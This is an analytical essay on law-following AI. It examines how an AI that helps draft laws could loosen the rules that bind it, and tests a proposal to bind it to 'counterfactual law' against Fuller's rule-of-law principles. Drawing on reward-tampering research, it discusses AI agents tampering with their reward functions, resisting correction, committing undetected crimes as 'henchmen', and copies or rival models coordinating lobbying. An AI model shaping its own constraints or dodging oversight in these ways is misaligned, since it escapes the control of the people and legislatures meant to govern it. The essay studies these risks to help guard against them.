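# Rule-of-law objections to an AI that obeys the law as it would stand without its own influence

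## Law-following AI, its influence on lawmaking, and Fuller's eight principles

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user or owner orders them. Legal scholars proposed the idea to hold capable AI systems to limits that human legislatures and courts have already worked out. But AI systems have begun to help change the law. An AI that obeys the law and also influences lawmaking could loosen the rules that bind it without breaking any. Any fix that ties the AI to something other than the law in force raises questions about the rule of law. A natural place to start on those questions is *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised 1969) by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller.

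### An agent that stops at the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the idea in *Law-Following AI*. They define an AI agent as a system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer, about as well as a human expert would. The agent works for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. Much safety research tries to get agents to do what their principals intend, a goal called intent-alignment. But an intent-aligned agent could still commit crimes, because some principals intend them.

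The preprint of *Law-Following AI* (2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal but has no separate commitment to obeying the law. A henchman avoids crimes that would hurt its principal more than they help, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it commits crimes that would benefit its principal and are unlikely to be detected. A law-following AI is also loyal, but it refuses to break the law for its principal, however unlikely it is to be caught. The definition in Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also includes refusing to use illegal methods to carry out a lawful order.

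Older scholarship on automating legal compliance mostly imagined programmers translating a short list of rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that unnecessary. A model can read statutes and judgments directly, so the agent would look up the law that applies, reason about it, keep track of changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The problem arises in keeping track of changes, though that task sounds routine.

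*Law-Following AI* focuses on central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and would let an agent run some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience to every law. It argues that the case for law-following is strongest where AI agents do the work of government officials. Lawsuits after the fact are already a weak check on officials, given immunity doctrines and the possibility of pardons, and an AI official would not fear prison. The paper proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. It favors law over a list of moral principles largely because democratically enacted law has a legitimacy that a company's list lacks.

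### An AI that helps write its own constraints

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field that studies how to design AI systems around legal rules and methods. One advantage they see in using law as a target is that the standard for the AI changes automatically when a legislature amends or repeals a statute. Engineers should be ready to remove constraints when the law becomes more permissive, as well as add them when it becomes stricter.

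That is convenient as long as the AI does not influence the amendment. If it does, Kolt and colleagues warn, the subjects of the law are in effect writing their own law without legitimate authority. They expect this to weaken law as a means of controlling AI and possibly to damage the rule of law more generally. They compare it with regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, and with "legal endogeneity", the sociologist Lauren Edelman's term for the way organisations that a law targets can come to determine what it requires.

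Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, traces the problem to an overlap of roles. AI agents are in practice subjects of law, because their actions either comply with it or do not. They are also becoming consumers of law, using contracts and perhaps courts, and are starting to produce and enforce it. Steering AI agents by rules that AI agents construct becomes, in Kolt's phrase, "dizzyingly circular". In his cryptocurrency example, an agent with influence over the rules might write laxer ones, or enforce the existing ones less strictly, and so clear the way for its own online transactions. Suppose the agent obeys a strict rule while drafting a looser one, which the legislature then adopts. The agent can now lawfully make the transactions that the old rule blocked. It has met the definition of a law-following AI throughout, so better compliance would not have prevented this.

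AI systems can shape the laws they follow without any plot to do so. Kolt points out that many different agents are likely to run on a handful of models, so an agent drafting a bill and an agent writing a judicial opinion may share the same values and habits of reasoning. A mild, unnoticed slant in the model would then appear in both the bill and the opinion. His real-world example is a non-legal document, the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. People invited Claude models to contribute, and the document credits several of them alongside five employees and says they often supplied first-draft text.

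Human lawmakers are also subject to the laws they make, and corporations routinely lobby over their own regulation, yet nobody tells a bank to obey the banking law it would have faced had it never lobbied. Influence over one's own rules therefore doesn't seem disqualifying in itself. Kolt and colleagues would point to differences in authority and control. Legislators hold an office that voters can take away, but an AI system holds no such office, and the point of making it law-following was to keep it under rules that people set. They suggest restricting what AI systems may do in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans. How well that would work depends partly on how involved AI already is in lawmaking.

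### AI in lawmaking so far

In the best-documented case, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT in 2023 for a bill to stop the city charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. A record from the city council, the Câmara de Vereadores de Porto Alegre, shows the chatbot's draft beside the version that the council's drafting staff made from it. In his 49-word prompt, Rosário requested the ban but did not say how it should work. ChatGPT returned eight articles, which included a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter, a waiver of water bills if the water department missed the deadline, and an exception for negligent owners. The staff reworded the draft, extended its protection beyond property owners to users of the service, and cut an article that would have let the department issue supplementary rules. The deadline, waiver and exception remained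 in the law that the mayor signed, Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993, de 23 de novembro de 2023* (2023).

The council had approved the ordinance unanimously in October (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*). Rosário had not told his colleagues where it came from, and he said afterwards that it would never have reached a vote if he had. There is no sign that it has since been repealed. Press accounts described the ordinance as written entirely by AI, which is slightly inaccurate because staff revised it. Oddly, a language model supplied legal terms that nobody had asked for, and they became law.

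Jeantet and Savarese also mention a case closer to the circularity problem. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models, including ChatGPT. The bill had not come to a vote when Jeantet and Savarese wrote about it.

Governments have since moved from single experiments to programmes. The United Arab Emirates indicated in 2025 that it would use AI to draft national legislation; Kolt, writing in March 2026, still lists this as a plan. The US Department of Transportation has already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was unpublished when Salon reported on it in *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026). The report, based on department records and interviews with staff, also describes a demonstration in December 2025 of rule-drafting with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan,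 wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that before a draft becomes a regulation, the agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule, and that a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary. These checks test whether the agency has given adequate reasons and stayed within its powers, not whether a model tilted the text in favour of AI systems. AI can also be used to help remove rules. Ascher recalls that DOGE, the government's former efficiency office, hoped to use it to help rescind half of all federal regulations within months. By July 2026 Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency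 questions*, was reporting mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

In none of these episodes did a law-following AI relax its own limits, and the liability for stolen water meters doesn't affect what a chatbot may do. The cases show that AI can influence the text of laws and that some lawmakers want to use it more. Its influence in the Porto Alegre case is unusually easy to trace because the prompt and both versions of the text are on record. A model's influence on a federal rule would probably be harder to trace, since the rule would also pass through agency lawyers, public comments and litigation.

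A possible remedy is to bind the AI to counterfactual law (the law as it would stand now if the AI had not influenced it) instead of enacted law (the law in force, as courts and officials recognise it). No published work appears to propose exactly this rule.

### King Rex and the eight principles

Counterfactual law would be odd because no legislature would have passed it and no official would have announced it. Fuller's book is useful here because he asks what a body of rules needs to work as law at all, whatever the rules require.

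Fuller derives the principles from a story about an imaginary king, Rex, who repeals all existing law in order to reform it, then finds he is too bad at generalising to write a replacement. He decides disputes one at a time, but nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He writes a code but keeps it secret. When his subjects object, he offers to judge each year's disputes at the end of the year, with hindsight, which doesn't help people who have to act before then. He then publishes a code so obscure that neither laymen nor lawyers can understand it. A clearer version contradicts itself. The next is consistent but makes impossible demands, including a ban on sneezing or fainting in the king's presence. He relaxes those demands, but then amends the code so often that no one can keep up. When the code is finally stable, Rex begins judging cases under it, but his judgments bear no relation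 to what it says, and he dies disillusioned with his subjects.

Each failure corresponds to something a legal system needs:

1. Generality: there are rules, and not just a fresh decision for each case.
2. Publicity, which Fuller calls promulgation: lawmakers make the rules available to the people they affect.
3. Prospectivity: rules govern future conduct, and retroactive ones are rare.
4. Clarity: people can understand what the rules require.
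5. Consistency: the rules do not contradict one another.
6. Possibility: the rules demand nothing beyond the powers of those they govern.
7. Constancy: the rules do not change so often that people cannot plan around them.
8. Congruence: official action matches the rules as announced.

Fuller thought that a system that fails totally on any one of the eight principles does not deserve to be called a legal system. Short of that, a system can follow each principle to a greater or lesser degree, and departing from one sometimes repairs a failure elsewhere. He imagines a statute that makes marriages void unless the certificate carries an official stamp, and a broken printing press that leaves the state with no stamps to issue. Passing a retroactive law to validate the marriages is then the decent thing to do. He regarded the principles mostly as ideals to approach, with publicity a partial exception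 because a constitution can specify exactly how a statute must be published before it takes effect. Anyone who objects that counterfactual law departs from one of the eight therefore also has to ask how far it departs and what the departure achieves.

A rule is knowable if a person or a court can find out with ordinary effort what it requires. Knowability draws on both publicity and clarity in Fuller's list, though he does not name it as a separate principle. A secret rule is not knowable however clear its wording, and neither is a published rule that no one can understand.

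Kolt has already applied six of Fuller's eight principles to AI, leaving out prospectivity and congruence. He worries that AI systems might produce law too quickly for people to follow, reason in ways people cannot understand, or set standards of care no human could meet. These worries concern law that AI makes, and neither he nor Fuller applies the principles to the law that an AI obeys.

Philosophers disagree about whether these principles are moral or only make law effective. Fuller called them the "inner morality" of law. He argued that governing people by rules treats them as responsible agents who can understand rules and answer for their conduct, and that a government insults them as such agents when it punishes them under rules that are secret or impossible to follow. H. L. A. Hart, the leading legal positivist of the period, replied in a 1965 review that this confuses morality with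 effectiveness. Poisoning also has principles, he observed, and following them makes a poisoner effective rather than moral. In a 1977 essay, Joseph Raz similarly compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife cut better whatever its owner's purpose. Raz did allow that deliberate disregard for the rule of law can violate human dignity, which brings his view closer to Fuller's.

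The objections to counterfactual law have force on both views. On Fuller's view, holding an AI to rules that the people it deals with cannot learn may wrong those people, even if the rules are good. On Hart and Raz's view, such rules work badly, because people cannot plan around a rule they cannot find, and a court will struggle to decide whether the AI has followed it. Defenders of law-following AI cannot easily dismiss this practical problem, because part of the proposal's appeal was that it offered a standard people outside the company could read and check.

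## What it means to obey the law as it would stand without the AI

Let L(t) be the enacted law at time t, including statutes, regulations and court decisions. Counterfactual law, L\*(t), is the law at the same time in the nearest history in which the AI had no influence on it. This history differs from the real one only as far as removing the AI's influence requires, so elections and recessions that had nothing to do with the AI still happen. An ordinary law-following AI obeys L(t), while an AI under the counterfactual rule obeys L\*(t).

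Suppose a statute requires lenders to give 30 days' notice before they repossess a car from a borrower who has stopped paying. One lender uses an AI agent to send the notices and order the repossessions. Copies of the same model lobby for the lenders' trade association and persuade the legislature to cut the notice period to 10 days. Without that lobbying, the period would have stayed at 30 days, so the lender's agent must still wait that long, while human debt collectors in the same town need wait only 10.

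The law is in effect the output of a process with two inputs: the AI's conduct, π, and everything that does not depend on the AI, w. If F is the lawmaking process, then

L(t) = F(w, π, t) and L\*(t) = F(w, π₀, t),

where π₀ is the AI's conduct in the baseline, the imagined history without its influence. The formula leaves open what the AI does under π₀, and also which AI systems count as "the AI". Different answers give very different laws. The formula also assumes that F has a definite output in a history that never happened, and whether anyone could discover that output is a separate problem.

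Obeying L\* is different from obeying repealed law, although L\* matches a repealed statute in the car example. If the legislature would have cut the period to 21 days on its own, L\* requires 21 days, a figure that never appeared in any statute. If AI lobbying defeated a bill that would otherwise have passed, L\* includes that bill even though no legislature passed it. And when a legislature repeals a law for its own reasons, the law disappears from both L and L\*. A snapshot rule, which holds the AI to a published copy of the law from a fixed date, would keep the period at 30 days in all these situations.

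L\* also differs from a forecast of future law. It is the law that would be in force now without the AI's influence, whereas a forecast predicts what the actual law will become. An AI that obeyed its forecast of next year's law would have an incentive to make that law lax. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a more modest use of prediction, in which an AI facing an unsettled legal question acts on its forecast of how a court would decide. This is a method for working out what L(t) requires, since the court would still be applying the statutes actually in force.

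### An agent scored by the goal it would have had

Counterfactual law closely resembles an idea in reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A program called the reward function calculates the reward from what happens. An agent that can alter this program, or influence the people who update it, may be able to increase its reward without doing its job. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study how to remove the agent's incentive to tamper in these ways.

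Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent change the reward settings itself. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects them all.

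One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. But if such an agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one. On the grid, it walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. An AI that judged its plans by today's statutes in the same way would have a reason to resist legal reform. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores the effect of future changes to its reward function. This agent avoids the problem but cannot plan for those changes.

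L\* is modeled on their other remedy, in which the agent acts in the real world but its score comes from the reward function that would have existed if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have corrected the program, so the agent collects diamonds. Flipping the settings doesn't raise its score, because the settings in the imagined history stay where they were. L\* replaces the reward function with the law, a step that Everitt and colleagues do not take.

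*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a process for learning a goal "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts about the world and not on what the agent does. The paper illustrates this with instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot affect its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own message. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again cannot affect its goal. It can still write a message, but doing so reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there. A snapshot rule corresponds to the first instruction, enacted law to the second, and L\* to the third.

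A weaker property, which Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable", requires only that the agent's conduct leave the expected goal unchanged. Their chess example shows why this is too weak. A coin toss assigns an agent to play white or black and rewards it if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite reward while still playing the assigned side. Each reward remains equally likely, so the expected goal is unchanged, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. For the same reason, requiring an AI's effects on the law to cancel out on average would not be enough.

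They also tested the counterfactual method in a small simulation. An agent could ask its mother or father whether it should become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. It became a banker and credited itself with 4.9 points, but scored −0.1 on the correct goal. The counterfactual agent went straight to becoming a doctor and scored 0.9. Across the experiments, though, the counterfactual agent had a built-in advantage, because its default policy was to ask the mother and the paper treats her answer as correct. If the default had been to ask the father, the opposite career would have been correct whenever the parents disagreed.

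A more serious obstacle to applying the method to law is that statutes affect more than the AI's own behavior. Everitt and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. A 10-day notice period, however, also governs human debt collectors, courts and rival lenders. Under L\*, the lender's agent has to wait 30 days, but the lender still profits from the shorter period if it gives the job to a human employee. L\* therefore removes the AI's motive to loosen its own limits but not its motive to change the law for everyone else on its principal's behalf.

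Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find a related gap when a person's preferences change. One objective they examine scores an AI by the preferences the person would have had at each moment without it. They apply it to Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. He would have kept that ambition if left alone, so the AI scores best by pushing him into poetry, which he then hates. An AI judged by preferences it has not influenced can therefore still be rewarded for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each one either left room for unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful. They suggest that the model could extend to the changing preferences of a whole society.

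### What the AI does in the imagined history

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that making a process uninfluenceable requires people to settle much of it rigorously in advance, because a process that people can amend along the way is almost certainly riggable. For L\*, the main thing to settle is the baseline. Carroll and colleagues also argue that influence in general has to be defined against a baseline, asking "relative to what?"

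"The law as it would stand without the AI" could mean at least three things. In a never-built baseline, the AI does not exist. In a silent baseline, it does its ordinary work but takes no part in lawmaking. In a proper-influence baseline, it may take part in lawmaking but uses no bribery, threats or deception. The table shows what happens to three changes in the real law under each baseline, taking "the AI" to mean AI systems generally.

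| Change in enacted law | Never-built | Silent | Proper-influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislators pass a licensing act because they worry about AI lenders | Missing from L\* | Part of L\* | Part of L\* |
| A committee changes the notice period after an AI answers its questions accurately | Missing from L\* | Missing from L\* | Part of L\* |
| A committee changes the notice period after an AI sends it forged letters from borrowers | Missing from L\* | Missing from L\* | Missing from L\* |

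The licensing act is the reason to reject the never-built baseline. If a legislature passed a statute because of AI, it would not have passed that statute in a world without AI. The statute is therefore missing from L\*, and an AI that obeys only L\* is exempt from it. A rule meant to stop AI from escaping legal control would thus exempt it from the laws written specifically to control it. The exemption holds even if no AI helped draft the statute or lobby for it, because the existence of AI itself influenced the law. Kolt mentions two real examples of AI legislation, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. Nobody would have written either in a world without advanced AI models.

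The exemption is smaller if only one model is removed from history instead of all AI. General AI statutes would still apply, because other models would have prompted them. But the model would be exempt from a statute that the legislature passed in response to harm the model itself caused. Everitt and colleagues identify the equivalent flaw in their own method. An agent may ignore a genuine correction to its reward function if the user would not have made that correction in the imagined history. They suggest designing the agent so that it does not resist changes to the learning process, which would let the user switch it back to its current reward function. The legal equivalent would be a power to return the AI to enacted law. That power could not depend on L\*, because the AI might then disregard it as a product of its own influence.

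The Fictive Approach, a different proposal, is easy to confuse with L\* because it also involves a hypothetical, and it too leaves out AI-specific statutes. O'Keefe (2025) describes it in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, where he notes that the law places duties on persons and AI systems are not persons, so it is unclear how one could break the law. Under the Fictive Approach, an AI breaks the law if it does something that would have been illegal for a human to do. O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach, under which the law gives AI agents duties of their own. One of his reasons is that no human could violate a statute that applies only to AI, so the Fictive Approach cannot enforce one. Another is that AI agents may copy themselves, erase their memories or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same.

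The Fictive Approach judges the agent's act under enacted law as if a human had done it, whereas L\* judges the act as the agent's own, under the law as it would stand without the AI's influence. Suppose AI lobbying has cut the notice period to 10 days and the lender's agent takes a car on day 15. A human who did that would break no enacted law, so the agent passes the Fictive test, but it violates L\*, which requires 30 days. A designer who removed all AI from the baseline would have to combine the two hypotheticals and ask whether a human doing the same thing would have broken the law of a world that never had AI. The Actual Approach would have nothing to apply, because legislators in that world would never have given AI agents duties.

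A silent baseline keeps the licensing act, provided that silence is defined narrowly. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at all. Such an AI would never have repossessed a car or angered a borrower, and so would never have provoked a statute about its behaviour. The baseline for L\* should instead assume that the AI did everything it really did except draft, testify, lobby or campaign. Some cases would still be unclear, because a chatbot that answers voters' questions about debt all day may influence an election without doing anything that looks like campaigning.

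A silent baseline also excludes good influence, which Carroll and colleagues count against every objective designed to stay close to the untouched history. In the rocks and diamonds example, the harmless policy included a visit to the user. Had the designers chosen complete inaction instead, the user would never have corrected the program, and the agent would have gone on collecting rocks. If an AI points out a drafting error in the repossession statute and the legislature fixes it, L\* may still contain the error. In Porto Alegre, a silent baseline would remove ChatGPT's contributions to the water-meter ordinance, including the 30-day deadline, and leave open what the councillor would have written without ChatGPT.

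The proper-influence baseline would keep such contributions. It has a partial precedent in the restrictions that O'Keefe and colleagues place on predicting court rulings. They say an AI predicting a ruling should not count on its ability to bribe or intimidate judges, hide evidence, lie under oath or talk the president into a pardon. They compare the AI to a US federal court that must apply state law and so predicts how the state's highest court would rule. The federal court may not base its prediction on a state judge being easy to bribe. O'Keefe and colleagues do not apply this restriction to lawmaking, but doing so would make L\* the law as it would stand if the AI had used only proper means.

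Someone would have to say which means are proper. "Improper" cannot just mean "illegal", because O'Keefe and colleagues exclude asking for a pardon, which is lawful. A test of illegality would also let an AI lobby to legalise a tactic and then use it. A designer could prevent this by judging each act under L\* as it stood on the day of the act, starting from a date before the AI had any influence. Formal models are little help in separating proper means from improper ones. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, and show that the same mathematics with a different story can make the influence seem welcome.

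The larger weakness is that most of the problem may come from proper influence. The unnoticed slant that worried Kolt involves no bribery or deception, so it would remain in L\*. The silent baseline would remove the slant, but it would also remove the helpful corrections.

### Many copies and rival models

O'Keefe notes that courts may need a doctrine for deciding when several instances of a model count as one actor. L\* cannot work without such a doctrine. Copies of the lender's agent at the trade association did the lobbying, and the agent itself never lobbied anyone. If only the agent's own influence counts, removing it leaves the law unchanged, so L\* allows repossession after 10 days and the rule has no effect.

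The baseline has to exclude the influence of all the copies at once. Giving each copy its own baseline fails even when every copy lobbied. Suppose a thousand copies each send the legislature a comment in favour of the shorter period, and 900 comments would have been enough to change the law. No single comment made a difference, so each copy could say that the law would have been the same without it, though together they changed it.

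Rival companies' models create the same difficulty. If two companies' models both lobby for the 10-day period, and either campaign would have succeeded alone, removing one model's lobbying still leaves the period at 10 days. Both models may then act on day 11. The companies could also trade favours, with each company's model lobbying for the changes the other company wants, because a model's own L\* removes only its own lobbying. If only one model lobbies and succeeds, lenders using it must wait 30 days, while lenders using the rival model wait 10. A borrower would need to know which model the lender uses to know when the lender might take the car.

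If the baseline removes the influence of every AI system but not the systems themselves, it closes these gaps and keeps AI-specific statutes. But each model must then obey the law as it would stand without its competitors' lobbying as well as its own. L\* also moves further from enacted law as AI takes a larger part in lawmaking.

### Four ways the two laws can differ

In the case of the lender's agent, L and L\* differ if we assume a silent baseline for all AI systems and assume that the legislature would then have kept the 30-day notice period.

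In Case 1 (stricter), AI lobbying cut the waiting period before repossession from 30 days to 10. The lender's agent still waits 30 days, which obeys both laws because the statute allows lenders to repossess after 10 days but does not require them to. The lender waits 20 extra days, as intended. But L\* is stricter only for the lender. A borrower's agent following L\* would treat the borrower as entitled to keep the car for the full 30 days. If it helped the borrower obstruct a lawful repossession on day 15, it could break enacted law.

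In Case 2 (laxer), AI lobbying raised the period to 60 days, perhaps because a consumer group used the same model to argue for reform. L\* still requires only 30. If the lender orders its agent to repossess on day 31, L\* gives the agent no ground for refusing, but carrying out the order breaks enacted law. The agent could satisfy both laws by waiting 60 days, since L\* permits repossession on day 31 without requiring it. But the rule as defined does not require the agent to wait. The one-way rule would, because under it the AI must always obey enacted law and must obey L\* only where L\* adds a restriction.

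Waiting doesn't help in Case 3 (incompatible), where one law requires a disclosure that the other forbids. Suppose L\* requires the lender to notify any co-signer of a missed payment within five days. After AI lobbying on privacy, enacted law forbids the lender to tell anyone but the borrower. When the borrower misses a payment, an agent responsible for sending such notices breaks enacted law if it tells the co-signer and L\* if it doesn't.

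Case 4 (status) concerns laws that settle who owns something or who holds an office. Suppose that, after AI lobbying, enacted law transfers a car to the lender as soon as the borrower defaults, while L\* leaves it with the borrower until a court orders otherwise. Under enacted law, the lender's agent is recovering the lender's own property, and the borrower has no right to sell the car. Under L\*, the borrower can still sell it, and the agent is taking another person's property. Neither law is stricter, because each restricts one party and frees the other. Similarly, if AI lobbying changed how the state chooses its vehicle registrar, different people may hold the office under L and L\*, and an agent instructed to follow the stricter law would not know whose signature makes a transfer valid.

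## Publicity: whether an unenacted law can be made public

A borrower who wants to know how long she has before the lender takes her car can look up the repossession statute, or ask a debt adviser who has read it. If the lender's agent obeys L\*, she may get the wrong answer from the statute, and there may be no other document to look up. On its face, that breaches Fuller's principle of publicity, though how seriously depends on what publication is for.

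### Why Fuller wanted laws published

Fuller thought it would be foolish to try to teach everyone every law, but his reasons for publishing laws hold even if hardly anyone reads them. If only one person in a hundred looks up the rules of her trade, she has a right to find them, and nobody can identify her in advance. Other people copy those they think are better informed, so a few informed people guide many others. Publication also lets people criticize a law, and it lets outsiders notice when the officials who apply the law disregard it.

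If a published law requires lenders to give 10 days' notice before repossessing a car, a debt adviser can tell hundreds of borrowers about it, a newspaper can complain that 10 days is too short, and a borrower whose car is taken on day 8 can show that the lender broke the law. None of them can do this with a rule that nobody has written down.

The legal philosopher Bruno Celano sets a higher standard in *Publicity and the Rule of Law*. He thinks publicity requires common knowledge, in which everyone knows the law, knows that the others know it, and so on, because people plan around how others will respond to the law. He imagines a government that sends each citizen the laws in a sealed envelope, so that everyone knows the law but nobody knows that anyone else does. A lender's private letter promising the borrower that its agent would wait 30 days would fall short in the same way, because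 a neighbour thinking of buying the car would still be planning around the 10 days in the statute.

Celano concedes that few citizens of a modern state know even a few statutes, and he requires only that people know roughly how laws are made, that an official and reliable record of the results exist, and that people know where it is published. Anyone can then find out what the law is, with a lawyer's help if necessary. It would be unfair to hold counterfactual law to a higher standard.

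### The objection in steps

Applied to counterfactual law, Fuller's principle gives a short argument:

1. People should be able to read the rules that govern their interests.
2. Counterfactual law has no official text.
3. Counterfactual law governs people's interests through the AI that obeys it.
4. So counterfactual law fails the requirement of publicity.

Premise 3 is obviously true of an agent that repossesses cars, but it isn't true of every agent. In *Secret Law*, a study of secret rules in US national security, Manes (2018) proposes judging such rules partly by their "external effects", meaning how directly and heavily they fall on the public. An agent that follows L\* has almost no external effects when it sorts its company's own files, but it has many when it refuses loans or screens benefit claims. Premise 3 is hardest to deny where agents do the work of officials. The other two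 premises are more open to dispute.

### A rule meant only for the agent

A defender of L\* could reply that the rule is an instruction to the AI. The borrower has no duties under it, so she doesn't need to read it any more than she needs to read the lender's staff manual. Only the AI has to obey L\*, so it is enough that the AI can work out what L\* requires.

*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen 1984) offers the best material for this reply. It distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the general public, from decision rules, which guide the officials who judge the public's conduct. The distinction goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are separate laws for different audiences. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only its own rules, and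 calls this "acoustic separation".

His main example is duress, the defence available to someone who commits a crime under threat. If people know about the defence, some may give in to threats too easily, but without it courts will punish people for yielding to pressure that the judges might have yielded to themselves. With soundproof rooms, the law can avoid this choice, because the public hears only that the crime is forbidden while judges hear that they should excuse anyone who acted under duress. Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems partly work this way, since some legal messages reach officials much more reliably than they reach everyone else. He concludes that the practice is compatible with the rule of law, though he says it leaves real moral dilemmas. Celano calls the compatibility debatable, "to say the least". In his view, the rule of law chiefly concerns how the law relates to ordinary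 people, so it isn't enough for officials to know the rules.

L\* would be a kind of decision rule, with the agent in the role of the officials. But Dan-Cohen also explains why decision rules usually have to match conduct rules. People read conduct rules as a guide to what officials will do, and it is generally unfair to disappoint the expectations that result. Leniency is an exception, because no one complains about escaping an expected punishment. The exception doesn't cover Case 2, where AI lobbying raised the notice period to 60 days but L\* still requires only 30. A borrower who has read the statute and loses her car on day 31 has good reason to complain.

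Case 1 is more like duress. The statute gives her 10 days, the agent waits 30, and she gets 20 days that she wasn't counting on. She would still have been better off knowing. On day 9 she might take out a ruinous short-term loan, or sell her tools, to save a car that the agent would not have taken for another three weeks. And if the agent mistakenly takes the car on day 15, she will look up the statute and conclude that the agent acted properly. Fuller's check against officials who disregard the rules is then missing, because only the agent, which the rule is supposed to restrain, knows what the rule requires. She might guess the rule from how the agent has treated other borrowers, as Dan-Cohen notes the public in his soundproof room might do with judges. But a guess from a handful of cases would not help her much in a dispute.

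A stricter rule can also harm people. Suppose enacted law once barred car loans to anyone who had been in their job for less than six months, and AI lobbying got the ban repealed. An agent following L\* would still refuse a loan to a newly hired nurse, even though she is entitled to borrow under every statute she can find. Human lenders also turn people down under stricter standards of their own, but that comparison belongs in the discussion of congruence. The nurse still has an interest in knowing the rule, even though it was never addressed to her.

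### Law without an enacted text

The premise that counterfactual law has no official text is only partly true. AI has not influenced most statutes, so for most purposes the enacted statute is also the text of L\*. In Case 1, the text is the old 30-day statute, which any law library will have. But if the legislature would have chosen 21 days on its own, no document contains the rule. The borrower cannot tell from the current statute which of these situations she is in.

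A law can also be binding without an enacted text. Judges developed much of the common law case by case, and many societies have binding customs that nobody enacted. Bentham detested the common law for this reason. In *Truth versus Ashhurst* (written in 1792), he compared it to the way people make laws for a dog, by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it. The usual reply is that courts publish their judgments with reasons, so although the first litigant may be in the dog's position, the next can ask a lawyer who has read the case. Fuller added that for much of the common law's history, judges were working out ideas of right and wrong that people already shared, so it mattered less that the rules were hard to look up.

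Custom is public in a different way. Celano, drawing on H. L. A. Hart, describes small communities in which everyone knows the rules because everyone lives by them. Celano remarks that full publicity seems to belong to societies that do not yet have a legal system.

Where L\* differs from enacted law, it has neither kind of publicity. Only the AI lives by it. Courts in the imagined history would have interpreted it, but nobody can read their judgments. Nor can the borrower use shared morality to choose between 10, 21 and 30 days. Real courts could publish judgments about L\* when people challenge an agent's conduct, and over the years these might become something like case law. Until then, Bentham's complaint would apply more strongly to L\* than it did to the common law.

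### Czech customs and tennis racquets

In two cases, the European Court of Justice considered written rules that were otherwise valid but that the people affected had no proper way to read.

The Czech Republic joined the European Union on 1 May 2004. Its customs authorities fined Skoma-Lux, a wine importer, for infringements between March and May of that year. According to Agence Europe (2007), they accused it of giving incorrect information about the customs classification of its imports. The EU regulation they relied on dated from 1993 but had not yet appeared in Czech in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. In *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007), the European Court of Justice held that the authorities could not enforce legislation unpublished in their language against individuals, even if those individuals could have learned of it by other means. The court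 reasoned that it would be unequal treatment to impose the same obligations on people who could read them in the Journal and on people who could not.

In the second case, according to the European Court of Justice's press release, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich in September 2005 because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded anyway, and they ordered him off the plane. Officials had counted the racquets as bludgeons. The list of prohibited articles was in an annex that the European Commission had never published, although the preamble to the regulation amending it stressed that passengers needed clear information about the list. The Court ruled in March 2009 that the annex had no binding force in so far as it sought to impose obligations on individuals. The reason, according to a passage quoted in *European court invalidates secret carry-on baggage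 blacklist* on the travellers' rights site Papers, Please!, is that people must be able to ascertain "unequivocally what their rights and obligations are".

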